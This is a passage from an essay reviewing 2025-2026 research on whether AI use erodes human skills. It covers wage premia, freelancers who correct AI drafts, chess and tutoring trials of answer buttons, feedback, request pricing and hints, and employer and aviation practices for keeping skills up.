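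Changes in pay can show which kinds of knowledge have become more valuable. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) used American survey data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterward, this premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. The pay gain from each extra year of experience rose by about 0.26 points for people three years into their careers, did not change at fifteen years, and fell by about 0.12 points at twenty-five.

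They suggest that AI supplies the sort of knowledge people learn from books, which makes schooling less scarce and practical judgement more valuable. Some late-career experience may be tied to ways of working that AI has made obsolete. If they are right, a junior job that teaches well is worth more than it used to be, though there may be fewer such jobs. The result also bears on the knowledge-collapse model, in which AI supplies knowledge of a particular situation. If AI were already doing that at work, we would expect early-career experience to lose value.

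These changes in pay are small and have other possible explanations. If firms now hire fewer but better beginners, as the payroll evidence might suggest, part of the rise in the value of early experience may reflect who gets hired. Another working paper using the same survey, by Absawy (2026), finds that the premium for education has risen. Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a 2023 change in how the survey records very high earnings. Most of the workers affected are in exposed occupations.

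### Freelancers who check AI's work

Freelancers have no employer to train them, so they rely on paid work for practice. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites research showing that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings after tools like ChatGPT appeared. Highly rated freelancers fared no better than the rest and may have fared worse. In Rajpal's ongoing interviews, freelancers said that clients now often draft work with AI and hire them to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work.

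Translators went through this earlier, when machine translation turned much of their work into correcting drafts for lower pay. Correcting a fluent but inaccurate translation can take more care than starting from scratch. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, a job reduced to its difficult parts should pay more, but these freelancers report that it pays less. Perhaps clients underestimate how hard checking is, or AI has reduced demand enough to force freelancers to accept lower rates. The remaining work may also be easier than writing the text from scratch.

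Rajpal argues in a position paper that writers who only correct AI drafts get less practice at writing, and will have little to offer once those drafts no longer need correcting. The paper does not test anyone's skills. People who could already write well may learn a good deal from correcting drafts, as the senior patent lawyers apparently did. The risk is greater for people who start out as correctors, because clients have no reason to pay them to write first drafts.

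## Which ways of using AI protect skills?

Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma", which *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) examines for AI. People get no practice if a tool does everything for them, but a tool that refuses too often isn't useful. Most advice on protecting skills proposes a compromise, such as making people wait, giving hints, asking for a first attempt, charging for requests, or having people occasionally work without AI. Researchers have tested several of these, mostly in short sessions followed immediately by a test. The most striking result comes from a much longer trial in which the groups differed only by a button.

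### A button that shows the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published the trial in 2025. They recruited 216 chess club members who had all trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the players trained at home for 12 weeks for a $10 base payment and bonuses of up to $150. They played against a chess program set to their own level. At critical moments, an alert showed that there was a best move to find but didn't reveal it. After the player moved, the program confirmed the choice or showed the move the player had missed.

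Everyone got these alerts. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they pressed it, according to Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap remained in tests some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

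The players with the button knew it was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. They still pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. Stronger players overused it as much as weaker ones. Having the button did less harm to the learning of players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar players without it. This is worrying for employers who trust experienced staff to ration their own use of AI.

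The players with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that using it made the training less rewarding. If learning rises in proportion to games played, playing fewer games would explain about 15 of the 34 points between the groups, and learning less in each game would explain the rest. Poulidis adds that the harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, while asking about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. This finding is less certain, because players chose when to press the button.

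The button slowed learning but did not make anyone worse at chess. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part, though those who signed up may have already been more motivated. Glessmer also doubts that the result fully applies to other subjects, because a chess program gives a clear right answer and a clear win, while an AI that offered things to consider would leave the learner more to do.

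Knowledge at Wharton recommends a 30-second wait before a hint, or a limit on requests per session. Both ideas fit the trial's result, but the trial didn't test them.

### Showing people how much they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's behaviour without taking any help away. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then answer six more without AI. During practice, most had a chat assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer on request.

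After each problem, some of these people saw a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It did not tell them to use the AI less. Others earned points based on how much they did themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

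| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Taken together, the groups with feedback scored 5 to 6 points higher on the test than the AI groups without it, and they asked for full answers less often. Maier and colleagues decided in advance to test only for changes in the direction they expected. Under the two-sided test that most trials use, both effects fall just short of significance.

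Feedback brought people back to about the level of those who had practised without AI, but no higher. There was little harm for it to prevent, because the gap between the AI-only and no-AI groups could easily be due to chance. This may be because the assistant gave guidance by default. Fewer than 40 percent of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61 percent of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. The two experiments differed in other ways, but an assistant that starts with guidance is easy to try.

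It is unclear why the feedback worked. People who received it were no better at predicting their own test scores, so it does not seem to have corrected an illusion of competence. It did make people less likely to keep asking for full answers. After asking for one, they asked for the next 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without. They may have felt watched, since a message about their conduct appeared after every problem. If so, the effect could wear off over weeks of ordinary use. The test came straight after practice, so whether the effect lasts is unknown.

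People who could earn points used the assistant less overall, but they did not ask for significantly fewer full answers, and they scored no better on the test.

### A price on each request

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged small amounts of real money for AI help. They had 124 American graduates solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned 15 cents for each solved puzzle, and each request cost one group 1.5 cents and another 2.7 cents.

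The group with cheap requests made 6.7 on average, and the group with expensive requests made 3.3. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few people the evidence is weak (p < 0.10, again one-sided). All three groups became quicker with practice, improving by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive requests and 1.32 with cheap requests. The difference in improvement between cheap requests and no AI is equally uncertain. The strongest result is the difference in speed on the final puzzles. The groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-request group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-request group and 92 for the group without AI.

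People who had asked for help also did worse in the final phase than people who had not, at 3.42 correct objects per minute against 3.86. This is weak evidence that asking caused the difference, because participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had the most reason to. When Wu and colleagues allowed for starting ability, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people improved. The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking did predict improvement, though only just, and they chose that too. Wu and colleagues recommend designs that encourage a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints, but they did not test any of these.

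Like the points, a price discourages good questions as well as lazy ones, so it protects practice partly by making the AI less useful.

### Hints, and a rule against moving on

Giving hints instead of answers has been studied longest in schools, where the guided mathematics tutor in Turkey avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a tutor adds anything to a practice website that already has videos and worked solutions. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee used the site for one mathematics lesson in March 2026. About half, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor designed not to give direct answers. Separately, some pupils could not move on until they had solved three problems in a row. That rule makes copying pointless, because a pupil who gets one answer from the AI still has to solve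 the next problem.

In the first exercise, pupils with the tutor spent about 1.6 minutes longer on a question and finished about one question fewer, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, pupils took a short test without the site. Among those under the three-in-a-row rule, pupils who had used the tutor scored about 3 points higher on the question that matched the first exercise, a difference of borderline statistical significance. That gain is small, but it is about as much as pupils gained from practising that exercise at all. The rule alone raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by 29 points but produced no clear gain on the later test.

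### Trying first

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, the 334-student trial described earlier, came closest to testing whether people should think before they ask AI. Students with restricted access had to read an economics text alone for the first ten of their 25 minutes. The researchers expected the wait to help, but these students scored 0.21 SD lower than those with full access (p = 0.066). Compared with students who had only the text, those with full access scored 0.34 SD higher, and those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which could be chance.

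The students spent the ten minutes reading rather than attempting a problem. They also had nothing to hand in, so the AI had no finished product to supply. Their only goal was to understand the text before a test without AI, and the wait kept them from getting useful explanations. The chess players, by contrast, could get the whole solution with one click. Taking the two trials together, I think withholding help is useful mainly when the AI can finish the task, but no trial has directly varied whether it can.

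A fixed wait may also be a poor sign of whether the user has engaged with the task, as *Who Thinks First?* (2026) points out. Someone can wait 30 seconds without thinking about the task. The paper instead studies an AI that unlocks once the user has done some work.

The effect of AI feedback on skills also depends on which attempts people ask about. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 users of an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after doing well than after doing badly. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse.

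### Whether people will put up with it

All of these measures make the tool more annoying to use. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on deliberate pauses in chatbots, in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes experiments with shaking text and randomly capitalised letters to slow readers down. The designers dropped both because they made the answers too hard to read, and also dropped ideas that users could easily get round.

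People can usually get around a restriction easily by opening an unrestricted chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students did this, and other research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them depend on the system more. The people who most need practice may be the first to abandon restricted tools.

Some people would welcome a restriction, however. When Poulidis and colleagues asked players who had had the button what they would like in future training, 40 percent chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) offers an economic model of why that could be sensible. If resisting temptation takes effort, AI can leave a junior researcher worse off even if she never uses it, although an extra option normally can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. In the same model, AI can also lead people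 to acquire more skill. The players' answer was hypothetical, and it is easier to prefer a tool without a button than to give the button up.

AI companies already offer a voluntary version of this restraint. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Study Mode, Google's Gemini has Guided Learning and Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode, all of which favour guiding questions over finished answers. Figures on how many people turn these modes on are scarce. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since most of the Tennessee pupils on Khan Academy barely used its tutor even after the site opened it for them. Pupils in Sierra Leone did use Guided Learning as intended, but their teachers had chosen it and were running the lesson. Maier and colleagues suggest building feedback into ordinary assistants so nobody has to opt in. That would reach far more people, including many who only want an email drafted and would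 find the feedback tiresome.

### What employers and professions do

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study, partly funded by Google, of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. The companies first judged their AI tools by how many employees used them, and later by time saved, better quality or new capabilities. None of these measures would reveal a loss of skill.

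Armstrong and Shah advise employers to set up guardrails that steer staff towards learning, to choose interfaces that keep people aware of what the system is doing, and to preserve teamwork, because colleagues teach one another. They point out that an employee who passes off unchecked AI work is unlikely to be caught, so they suggest that employers plant random errors or set surprise tests, and reward staff who stay vigilant.

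The group based these recommendations on interviews and older research on automation, and did not test them. Planted errors look the most promising, because they give people something to find when they check a reliable tool. The accountants in Northern Europe might have kept reading their program's reports if one in fifty had contained a deliberate mistake. The employer would have to catch every planted error before it reached a client.

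Aviation goes further and makes some unaided practice compulsory. US rules require airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including an instrument arrival and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise is close to the emergency that most of Casner and colleagues' pilots handled badly. The rule does not cover navigating without the flight computer, which those pilots had also lost. In medicine, some countries, such as Australia, require practitioners to have worked recently, but a doctor who used AI in every recent case would presumably meet that requirement.

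### Who would pay

Practising without AI takes time. Danish chatbot users saved about an hour a week on average in 2024, so an employer who set aside an hour a week for work without AI would have used up the whole saving. Current models probably save more time, and few people need to practise everything. The retail analyst might explain one month in four herself and let the AI draft the rest.

Armstrong and Shah look mainly to employers to protect skills, but they also want training institutions to invest more in people with deep knowledge of fields such as medicine and computer science, and public policy to make good practice easier. Employers that are held responsible for mistakes, such as hospitals and airlines, have a clear reason to pay for maintaining skills. Other employers face the problem Becker described, since a worker can take her skills to a rival that spent nothing on them.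 A freelancer has to maintain her skills in her own unpaid time.

AI companies could take on some of the burden by making guidance the default, but a company that does so alone risks losing impatient users to competitors. A rule like the one for airlines avoids that risk because it applies to every competitor. Such a rule would be much harder to write for office work, where nobody has agreed which skills people must keep.
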